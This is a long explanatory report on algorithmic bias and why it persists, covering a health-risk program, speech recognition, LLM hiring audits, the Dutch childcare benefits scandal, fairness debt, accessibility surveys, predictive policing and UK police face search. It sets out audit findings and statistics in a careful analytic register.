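The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Among those at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

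The developers could have checked the program's accuracy for each group and still found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The program would have passed because the check used the same proxy, cost. It would also have passed a paired test, since changing only a patient's race can't alter the score when the program doesn't use race.

To test whether the choice of cost was to blame, the researchers trained three new programs on the same data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

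| What the program predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It made the program somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the hospital has to decide which patients it wants the program to find.

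In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the program was meant to predict, which no program could know beforehand, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a different target would achieve.

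Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to test a version that replaced cost with an index combining cost and health. In that trial, on the manufacturer's data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, but in 2019 releasing an improved version was still only a goal. According to a 2019 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the developer, Optum, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". The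 civil liberties group NYCLU reports that New York State officials asked UnitedHealth Group, which sells the program, to show that the program did not discriminate.

Other researchers have since used the case to look for earlier warnings. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a measure called AEquity. Its developers say it can identify the least biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients. If they are right, a hospital could run this check before adopting a program.

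### Speech recognition

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person spoke. If someone says "please renew my library card" and the system writes "please renew my library car", the rate is one in five, or 20%.

In the best-known benchmark, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the same companies' products on people from Washington State, including Yakama speakers, who belong to a Native American people, and speakers it calls ChicanX, a term for Americans of Mexican descent.

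| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| Black | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

Scott and colleagues' figures show more variation across systems than the consistent gaps they describe. IBM's product made as many errors for white speakers as for Black speakers, so an auditor who compared only those two groups would have passed it, but its error rate for ChicanX speakers was 35%.

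Amazon's product is fairer than Apple's by one measure and less fair by another. The error rate for ChicanX speakers is higher than for white speakers by 6 percentage points with Amazon and 10 with Apple, but the ratio between the two rates is slightly larger for Amazon (1.9 compared with 1.7). A ChicanX speaker would still do better with Amazon, whose system made fewer errors for that group than Apple's did for white speakers.

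The usual explanation is that developers trained the systems on an unrepresentative mix of voices. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes the disparities mainly to training recordings of Standard American English, disproportionately from white speakers. Scott and colleagues' results provide some support for this. Everyone in their test read listed words in the same short sentence, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain the gaps. Many errors involved sounds that vary between communities, such as the vowels that distinguish "caught" from "cot". But the researchers could test only the finished products, so the cause could be unbalanced recordings or some other choice in how the companies built or tuned their systems. Grammar may cause further errors in ordinary conversation. Other researchers have found that these systems mishandle the African American English use of "be"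 for habitual actions.

The Washington figures also come from only 16 people, four in each group. The Black speakers' average error rate across the four systems was 20%, which could mean that three of them had a rate of 15% and the fourth had 35%. The paper appeared in 2025, but its tests date from 2022, and companies continually update their products. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, finds that studies consistently report higher error rates for these speakers. The direction of the gap is therefore well supported, but its present size is uncertain.

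### Software that judges job applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the economists' paired test to 14 large language models. They gave the models fictitious applications for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

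GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and it made the same decision for both candidates in the other 94% of pairs. A field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a slightly smaller gap of 1.6 points.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, had no clear preference. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

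Gao and colleagues point out that a preference in either direction is unfair. They think companies probably reversed the bias, and then brought it closer to zero, by further training the models to behave acceptably. But their evidence for the original bias comes from a single model from 2023, and successive models differ in much more than this training.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable difference between groups in either direction. They gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and emergency medical cases with 40 pairs of first names and surnames. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 points, well within the range of chance. To test their method, they also planted artificial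 disparities in some of the data. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a slight bias.

How an auditor sets up a test can affect the result as much as the applicant's race. A model asked to rank four applications that differed only in the names always returned a tie. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show how it would treat real applicants. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. In those rankings, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race or gender.

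An effect of position can do harm because software that sends applications to a model has to list them in some order. If a developer chose alphabetical order, Adams would have a small advantage over Zhang in every ranking. This neutral rule would put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage, as in the Toronto schools that Stinson describes. Shuffling the list would prevent this.

Both studies tested general-purpose models with short instructions. The products that employers buy, including one from Workday that is now the subject of a class action in California, may add their own rules, scores and data on past hiring. Changing the names on applications also reveals only some of the possible problems. A tool that marks down gaps in employment would pass a paired test, because it would treat identical histories alike whatever the names, but it could still reject more women if more women had taken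 time off to raise children.

### Nationality and childcare benefits

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses documents from the data protection regulator and parliament to show that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants who were not Dutch citizens received higher risk scores.

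When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The officials handling these cases could not see why a score was high, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

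The developers listed nationality among the model's inputs, where anyone with access to the list could have found it. Amnesty International infers from its inclusion an assumption that foreigners were more likely to cheat or make mistakes. That assumption was hidden from the people it affected. The model also adjusted itself as it processed cases, so nobody may have chosen how heavily nationality should count.

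The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed the records of everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018, and described the work in an article for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Getting the first set of data took about five months. For each process, the Institute calculated an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of selection divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the odds are equal. If officials select 10% of one group and 2% of the other, the odds are 10 to 90 and 2 to 98, so the ratio is about 5.4.

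| Process | Odds ratio for people of foreign descent, 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High allowance, high risk" rule | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF (an enforcement programme) | 16.10 | Cancelled |
| "Calculator" | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Blacklist (estimated from a sample) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If half of all claimants were of foreign descent and the authorities selected only a few of them, a ratio of 5.74 would mean that about 85 of every 100 people selected were of foreign descent. For the "calculator" in 2018, the figure would be only 54. The Institute still counted the calculator as a disadvantage for people of foreign descent, because the difference was in the same direction in both years.

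The 8.39 figure does not measure the effect of the citizenship question, because the Institute compared people by descent, and many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. The Institute also did not adjust for income or family circumstances. Amnesty notes that the authorities' policies affected poorer people more often, and that many of them belonged to ethnic minorities, so part of the gap could remain even if the model ignored nationality. The ratios for intent or gross negligence, which the Institute reconstructed from officials' case notes, suggest that the problem extended beyond the model, but the model had already influenced which cases those officials saw.

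The government is still compensating parents. Officials have completed nearly all the full assessments and are now settling claims for further damages, according to a letter to parliament available as 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026). The number of victims is in dispute. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

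Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission set up after the scandal advised the government in June to stop data-driven profiling in its services altogether, which goes further than removing nationality. The commission reasoned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a prohibited distinction.

### Why published audits may over-represent failures

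Researchers and regulators tend to audit systems where they already suspect a problem, as the Dutch Institute did after several dozen complaints, so the audited systems are not a random sample. A finding of bias is also more newsworthy than a finding of none, which may affect which results researchers write up and journals accept.

Even a careful researcher who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. If there are no real differences and the researcher makes 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 84%. A researcher who published only that result would describe a fair system as biased. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by fixing their comparisons in advance and correcting for how many they made.

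Small studies can also exaggerate real disparities. Suppose the true gap between two groups is 2 percentage points, and a study's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is also 2 points. The study will reach significance only if it measures a gap of at least about 4 points. If only significant results get published, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true value. A study by Lukk found that models rated requests for charitable aid 0.090 points higher on average when the applicant had a Black name. Vohra and Ravikiran later measured a smaller advantage in hiring, 0.047 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Lukk's estimate may have been exaggerated in this way, but the different setting could equally explain the drop.

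Some failures are never reported publicly. Most large commercial systems are proprietary, and a company that finds a problem in its own product has little reason to announce it. Published audits are therefore good evidence about the systems they cover, but a poor basis for estimating what share of all software is biased.

### From an unequal result to its cause

Unequal output can have many causes, and an auditor who sees only the output has to guess among them. Identifying the decision responsible requires documents or code that record it, or a test that changes only that decision. At the library, a developer could lower the minimum surname length from three letters to two and resubmit the same surnames. If the software now accepts Ng, Li and Wu, the three-letter minimum caused the earlier rejections.

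Obermeyer and colleagues fully meet this standard. They knew what the program predicted and from which data, and they changed the target while keeping everything else the same. The manufacturer then made a similar change on its own data and removed most of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Barriers such as transport, work and distrust of doctors are likely reasons, but these lie outside the software.

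The Dutch case partly meets this standard. Documents show that the model used nationality, which is more than most audits can prove about a design decision. But Amnesty relied on those documents and the Institute on records of who was selected, so neither measured how the scores would change without nationality. A fair test would rescore the same applications with a version of the model built without it. The gap might shrink only a little if the new version relied on proxies such as income or postcode.

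The speech recognition studies do not meet the standard. A company could settle the question by training two versions of its system on the same number of hours of speech, one with its usual recordings and one with a balanced mix of speakers, and giving both the same test. The hiring studies don't meet it for race or gender either, because the researchers compared finished models that differed in size, data and training. A developer could test this by running the same pairs of applications through one model before and after the training that supposedly reversed its bias. Listing order is the only clear cause, because Vohra and Ravikiran varied it themselves.

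## Why is a built-in assumption hard to change after release?

A built-in assumption is hard to change after release mainly because other programs and records come to depend on it, while the people it shuts out rarely appear in the data a team looks at. Sometimes the software also produces records that seem to confirm the assumption. These problems can arise even when the team wants to fix the assumption. At the library, a developer who has traced the rejected surnames to the three-letter rule can delete the rule in a minute, but changing the gender field could take her a year, even if nobody objects.

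### What depends on one column

The gender column in the library's member table is required and holds either M or F. Suppose the library decides to make the question optional and let people answer in their own words. (Dropping the question would be simpler, but in this example the county wants membership figures by gender.)

| What must change | The change | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Database column | Allow empty values, and text longer than one letter | The library's developers |
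| Validation rule | Stop requiring M or F, and allow later changes | The library's developers |
| Interface to the regional catalogue, which lets members borrow from other towns | Accept any text, or nothing | The company that runs the catalogue |
| Old records | Find out which members would now answer differently | The members, since only they know |
| Yearly statistics | Add categories, and explain the break in the series | The county's statistics office |

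The developers could finish the changes in the first two rows in an afternoon, but the catalogue would then reject every new member whose gender is recorded as anything other than M or F. The company that runs the catalogue serves 40 libraries and has no particular reason to rush a change for one of them.

Blank answers can also cause errors that nobody notices, because the program doesn't crash and the figures look reasonable. Suppose a report calculates the number of women by subtracting the men from the total. If 4,000 of 10,000 members are M, 5,500 are F and 500 are blank, the report will count 6,000 women instead of 5,500.

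The old records are even harder to correct. Some members chose F only because the form required an answer, and the table doesn't show which ones. The library could write to everyone, but if three in ten reply, the column will mix answers to the old and new questions for years. A fall in the number of women recorded could then mean that women are leaving or that more people are skipping the question.

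Developers often handle such a change by adding a new column beside the old one, moving the other programs across one at a time, and deleting the old column once nothing reads it. This is safe, but they may never reach that last step. If five outside organisations each have an 80% chance of adapting within a year, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is 33%. Until all of them have adapted, the library has to send M or F for people who gave neither answer.

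A change in the law can prompt people to change a built-in assumption. Most American databases allowed marriages only between a man and a woman, according to New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People*, and the legalisation of same-sex marriage prompted a redesign nicknamed "Y2gay". The law gave everyone who ran such a database a reason to change it at about the same time, whereas the library has no comparable reason to offer the catalogue company.

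### Facebook's gender field

Facebook changed the gender question its users saw but kept giving other programs the old answers. Rena Bivens of Carleton University traced ten years of Facebook's design decisions in *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed*, and describes the main findings in Culture Digitally's *Programming Violence*. In 2004, Facebook's profile page had an optional gender question with two answers. Because people could skip it, the database needed three values: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. Facebook later added a compulsory gender question to the sign-up page.

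In February 2014 Facebook added a "custom" gender setting to the profile page, with 56 new options such as agender and genderqueer. Anyone who used it also had to choose a pronoun ("he", "she" or "they"). Bivens queried Facebook's data with the Graph API Explorer, a tool for testing what Facebook passes to other programs. The gender it returned depended on the pronoun, not on the option the person had selected. It listed someone who chose "gender questioning" and "she" as female, and returned no gender for someone who chose "they".

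The queries show that a program requesting these users' gender through Facebook's API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program gets data from another, still received a value from the old list. The person who had chosen "gender questioning" could not have known this from the profile page. Bivens concludes that the database itself stored these users as male, female or nothing. The queries don't quite establish this, because an API need not return everything the database holds, and Facebook must have kept the custom label somewhere to display it on profiles.

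Bivens thinks advertising was an important motive, because marketers want gender data in two categories. Existing programs' dependence on the old options would explain the same result, since programs written before 2014 expected "male", "female" or nothing, and some might have failed if they had received "genderqueer". Translating the new options into the old ones would have suited both advertisers and programmers, so we can't tell from the queries which mattered more.

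By February 2015, Facebook users with the American English version could type any gender they liked. A year later, according to Bivens, new users still had to choose male or female on the sign-up page before they could change it on their profile page. She also points out that the three values the software stored for gender in 2004 became an opening for people outside those two categories.

### People who never become users

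A team can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, and it usually learns about its software from the people who use it. Suppose 1,000 residents apply for a library card and 50 can't pass the name check. The library surveys the 950 who became members, and 855 of them (90%) say they are satisfied with registration. If the library could also survey the other 50, and none were satisfied, the figure would be 85.5%.

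Even 85.5% wouldn't cause much alarm, since an average can hide a small group's failures. A more specific question gives a less accurate result. If the survey asks "Did the form accept your name?", 100% of members will answer yes, although the form accepts only 95% of applicants' names. Better wording or a higher response rate won't help, because the library surveys only members, and the applicants it needs to hear from were rejected before they could join.

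An experiment can fail in the same way. The library might suspect the name check is a problem and remove it from the renewal form for a random half of its members. Both halves would renew equally easily, so the library could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the check does no harm.

Records of rejected entries are a much better source, but they can become misleading too. Suppose the 50 rejected residents warn their friends and relatives, and the next year only 20 people with such names apply. Rejections fall by 60% even though the form hasn't changed, and a manager looking at the chart would think somebody had fixed it.

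Researchers have simulated a similar problem in crime forecasting, where the missing people are victims who don't report crimes. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. Akpinar's team simulated crimes to match how often people in each district become victims, then deleted some to match how often victims there report them. Two quite different forecasting methods both predicted fewer crime hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual crime rate. Changing the method didn't solve the problem because both methods used the same incomplete reports.

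### Records that confirm the prediction

The distortion can grow if a program's output influences which records it receives next. Predictive policing is the best-studied case. The software forecasts where crime will happen, the police send patrols there, and the crimes they find go into the data for the next forecast. One such product, PredPol, used a method developed to predict earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays Haskins's explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better than crime. Seismographs are everywhere, so they record an earthquake wherever it occurs, but police mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol.

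Ensign and colleagues analysed this loop in 2018 with a model that mathematicians call a Pólya urn. In its simplest form, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B:

1. The urn holds one ball for each crime on record, marked A or B.
2. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the neighbourhood marked on it.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball with that neighbourhood's letter.

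Suppose the officer finds a crime on 60% of days spent in A and 30% of days spent in B, and the urn starts with ten balls for each (all these figures are invented). A has twice as much crime, so one might want the officer to spend two-thirds of the time there. But A gains balls faster both because it has more crime and because the officer goes there more often. If the discovery rates are a and b, and the counts start equal at n, then on a typical course the counts follow

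B/n = (A/n)^(b/a).

Here b/a is one half. After roughly 1,950 days, A has 1,000 balls and B has about 100, so the officer goes to A on ten days out of eleven. B's share keeps shrinking towards zero, although its crime rate never changes.

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime but A starts with 20 balls and B with 10, perhaps because of where the police used to patrol, A's expected share stays at two-thirds permanently. Chance may move the actual share up or down, but nothing in the procedure moves it back towards a half.

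The police could learn the true crime rates from the same records if they also counted visits. In the first example, the officer found 990 crimes on 1,650 days in A and 90 on 300 days in B, which gives the correct rates of 60% and 30%. Ensign and colleagues proposed corrections to the data going into their model, so the loop results from how the police use the records and could be avoided. But such a correction needs a reliable log of patrols and assumes that officers look equally hard in both places.

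A simulation by Chapman and colleagues comes close to isolating the feedback loop. They spread artificial crimes evenly and at random over a map, ran PredPol's method on them, and sent police to the ten highest-ranked areas. After 48 simulated days, clear hot spots had formed, although the original data had none. When the researchers stopped feeding the police's discoveries back into the forecasts, no hot spots appeared. Chapman's team blamed the theory of crime behind the model. Semsar and colleagues object that the experiment varied only the data, not the model, and that sending police to only ten areas would create some concentration under any ranking.

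Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, an older approach that uses simple statistics to find where crime has been high. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, including one with PredPol trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the extra officers went to white neighbourhoods. An earlier simulation with drug crime data from Oakland had found that PredPol's method would disproportionately target Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The loop can therefore amplify different biases in different cities, and replacing the software with simple statistics doesn't remove the loop.

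The main field experiment, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* by Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues, found no significant difference in the proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group. In this randomised trial in Los Angeles, human analysts chose the patrol areas on some days and the algorithm chose them on others. The AI Incident Database notes that PredPol's founders ran this research, which raises a question about its independence. Unlike the simulations, the trial compared the algorithm with analysts, whose choices might have had the same bias, and it didn't follow where police would concentrate after long use. The models show that the loop can happen and under what conditions, but none of these studies measured it in a working police department.

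The library's surname column is a simpler case. It is complete only because the form requires a surname, and this can't get worse with time because the column is already 100% filled in.

### Has anyone measured fairness debt?

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that make later changes expensive. In this analogy with borrowing money, the principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work it causes for as long as it stays. De Souza Santos and colleagues extended the idea to fairness debt, which they define as design, implementation or managerial choices that "offer short-term benefits" but can make later changes costly or unfeasible, with significant effects on society.

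They list eight causes, all of them forms of bias:

- cognitive bias, from developers' own preconceptions
- requirements bias, from specifications that leave people out
- design bias, in the structure of the program or its screens
- historical bias, from old data and past decisions
- training bias, from unrepresentative data
- model bias, from errors or simplifications in the mathematics
- testing bias, when nobody tests for unfair results
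- societal bias, from discrimination in the surrounding society

These causes can contribute to one another. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bias in the requirements can become a bias in the design or the tests, as the compulsory surname did at the library.

Fairness debt differs from financial debt because much of the burden falls on people outside the team that created it. A technical shortcut usually slows the team's own later work. Suppose making the surname optional would have taken an hour before release, but now takes 60 because other programs read the column. If the rule also makes 50 residents a year lose two hours each, the repair would save residents as much time as it took in about seven months. But the library's budget includes only the 60 hours of repair work, not the 100 hours residents lose each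 year.

That calculation uses invented numbers because there seem to be no real ones. De Souza Santos and colleagues cite research that puts the interest on technical debt at 25% of development effort, but they leave the measurement of fairness debt to future work, and later studies have described it further without quantifying it. In *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024), 22 people working on AI projects explained how they find and handle bias. One had realised the importance of diversity when a model recognised only actions performed by white people. Another said that a bias discovered after release becomes more a matter of crisis management. Their remedies included collecting more varied data and retraining the model, but the study didn't record how many hours these took or whether they would have been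 less work earlier.

De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, looked for early warning signs of bias, by analogy with "code smells", the untidy patterns that suggest technical debt. They drew on 25 professionals at one company headquartered in Brazil and named six signs, including unbalanced datasets, improvised testing and teams of very similar people. The descriptions of the four projects match those in the 2024 study, so the two studies probably shouldn't count as independent evidence. The researchers also didn't test whether projects with more of these signs turned out less fair.

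Broccia and colleagues come closer to a measurement. In their method, analysts go through a process step by step and rate each possible source of unfairness by its likely impact and frequency. In the recruitment procedures of two organisations, they found such hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements. This figure counts the places where experts judged that something could go wrong, but it doesn't measure the cost of delaying a fix. For now, fairness debt is a useful name for a plausible pattern, and the claim that its cost grows with time rests mostly on the analogy with debt.

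### A million home pages, year after year

Accessibility offers better data, because a program can check thousands of products for the same fault again and again. Every year since 2019, the American organisation WebAIM has run an automatic checker on the home pages of about a million popular websites. The checker looks for violations of the W3C's accessibility guidelines. Many of these reflect an unstated assumption about users, such as that everyone can see a picture or read pale grey text. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, collects the results:

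| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least one detected failure | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

The share fell by less than two percentage points in seven years. The same six types of error have dominated throughout, including low contrast, images without a text description and form boxes without labels. They made up 96% of all errors found in 2026, although programmers have long known how to fix them.

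Ott suggests that a statistician would probably treat the 2026 rise as normal variation, since both the list of sites and the pages themselves can change from year to year. Sampling error can't explain the rise, because it would be only about 0.02 points for a million pages.

The percentage of pages with errors is also a harsh measure, because a page with one error counts the same as a page with 500. The average number of errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, as WebAIM (2025) reported, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. In 2025 the average home page had 1,257 elements (pieces such as links, images and boxes), 61% more than six years earlier, and about 4% of them had an error. As a page grows, it can have fewer errors per element and still put more obstacles in front of a blind visitor. Pages with few errors had been improving, while those with many got worse.

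*Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026), WebAIM's comment on the latest results, offers as one explanation that many organisations find the effect on disabled users easy to overlook. That would fit the problem of missing feedback, but the survey can't test it. The survey covers only home pages and only errors that a program can detect, so the true failure rate is certainly higher. It also can't show whether a particular error persisted, because a site may have fixed one error and introduced another between surveys.

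### Following the same faults in Android apps

Fok, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*, followed individual faults over time. They chose popular free apps and wrote a program that explored each one monthly, pressing buttons and recording what was on every screen. They collected 13 sets of data on 312 apps between December 2019 and March 2021. They looked for buttons and images that had no label in the code. A screen reader announces such a button as something like "Unlabeled, Button", so the user can't tell whether it opens the shopping basket.

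On average, 55.6% of these elements lacked a label, and the researchers detected no overall improvement over 16 months. The unlabelled share of one class of button fell from 47.3% to 39.1%, but a more common class of image did not improve.

Developers of the apps studied repaired 169 missing labels and lost 38 that had been there before. In the same period, the apps gained 4,705 new elements, of which 2,498 had no label, or about 15 new faults for every repair. The new elements were about as likely to be faulty as the old ones (53.1% compared with 53.9%), so the failure rate stayed roughly the same. Redesigns could even make things worse for blind customers who had memorised the old screens, because they had to learn the new ones. The delivery app DoorDash replaced or removed 17 unlabelled elements in one redesign, but many of the new ones had no label either, including the "plus" button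 for ordering more of an item.

Developers sometimes postpone accessibility on the grounds that they can add it once an app becomes popular. The study gives this little support. Apps with more than 500 million downloads had fewer missing labels, but below that level popularity made no detectable difference. Google had made 18 of the 43 apps above it, and its apps had low failure rates generally, so the company's habits may explain the result better than the downloads do. (The researchers compared different apps at different levels of popularity. They didn't watch one app grow from a thousand users to a billion.)

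Dependence can't explain much of this, because a label is a short piece of text, and adding one seldom requires anyone else to change a program or database. Lack of opportunity isn't a good explanation either, since the app had a new version at 82% of the repeat visits. Missing feedback might be part of it, because blind people who can't use an app may just delete it, but the study had no data on complaints.

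The repairs suggest that developers' knowledge was incomplete or that they responded to individual reports. Zillow, a property company, fixed most of the missing labels in two of its apps at the same time, probably because the apps shared code. The developers of the television app FOX Now labelled four buttons in the navigation bar, "Home", "Live", "Search" and "My Account", but left two others on the same screen unlabelled. They evidently knew how to add a label, but the data can't show whether they knew that the other two buttons lacked one.

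## Why do organisations keep systems they know to be biased?

Organisations sometimes keep a biased system because they would lose something by repairing it, and the people it harms have little power to complain or go elsewhere. That explanation fits two British cases. For years the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has run a face search for the police and an online checker for passport photographs, although tests had shown that both worked less well for some groups. The explanation also fits two cases in which companies repaired their systems within months. But the four systems differ in so many ways that other explanations fit them too.

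### A face search for every police force

The Police National Database lets British police forces share intelligence. The Home Office added face search to it in 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests. An officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a doorbell camera. Software from the company Cognitec then compares it with about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

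The software gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1 and lists the photographs that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian based partly on internal police documents, reports that the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. In the Home Office's tests the next year, the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but it produced more false positives for women than for men and its performance varied by race. The Home Office therefore had a warning in 2022, and it commissioned independent tests in the winter of 2023.

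Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, and Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal a week later.

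### What a higher threshold changes

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national centre for measurement, describes the tests in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, to search about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each main ethnic group and gender. When a volunteer's photograph was in that collection and the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

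If the person in the probe image isn't in the database, the software should return nothing, but it may return a stranger who scores above the threshold. The middle column below gives the share of such searches that returned at least one wrong person at a threshold of 0.8. The last column gives the share of people in the database whom the software found at a threshold of 0.9.

| Person in the probe image | Wrong person listed at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
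|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

Nearly all the false positives for Black people involved women. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so testing by race alone would have missed most of the pattern.

At 0.9 the software listed no wrong people from any group, but it missed 8% of the people it should have found. Its miss rate also differed by group, at 13% for Black people and 2% for Asian people. A missed match may let a suspect go free and leave a victim without an answer, while a false positive can send police to the home of someone whose only connection with the crime is an old custody photograph.

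A small difference in scores can produce a hundredfold difference in false positives. Suppose the best-scoring stranger averages 0.60 for one group and 0.70 for another, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06 (these figures are invented). A threshold of 0.8 is 3.3 standard deviations above the first average but 1.7 above the second. About 0.04% of searches in the first group would return a stranger, compared with about 4.8% in the second. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reduce the second group's rate to 0.04% and the first group's to almost zero.

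The exact ratios in the real test are imprecise. About 1,600 of the searches were of white volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% is about one false positive, and one more would have doubled it. The figure for Black women comes from 60 people with about ten photographs each, and a few women with many lookalikes could have raised it considerably. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the laboratory found it statistically significant.

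### What the police lost

According to the police documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000, so it is easy to see why detectives objected.

These figures don't show how many suspects the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. If every match at the old setting was correct, the new setting was 0.9, and images from real crimes gave results like the laboratory's, the share of searches with a match would have fallen only from 56% to about 51%. It fell to 14%, so at least one of those assumptions must be badly wrong.

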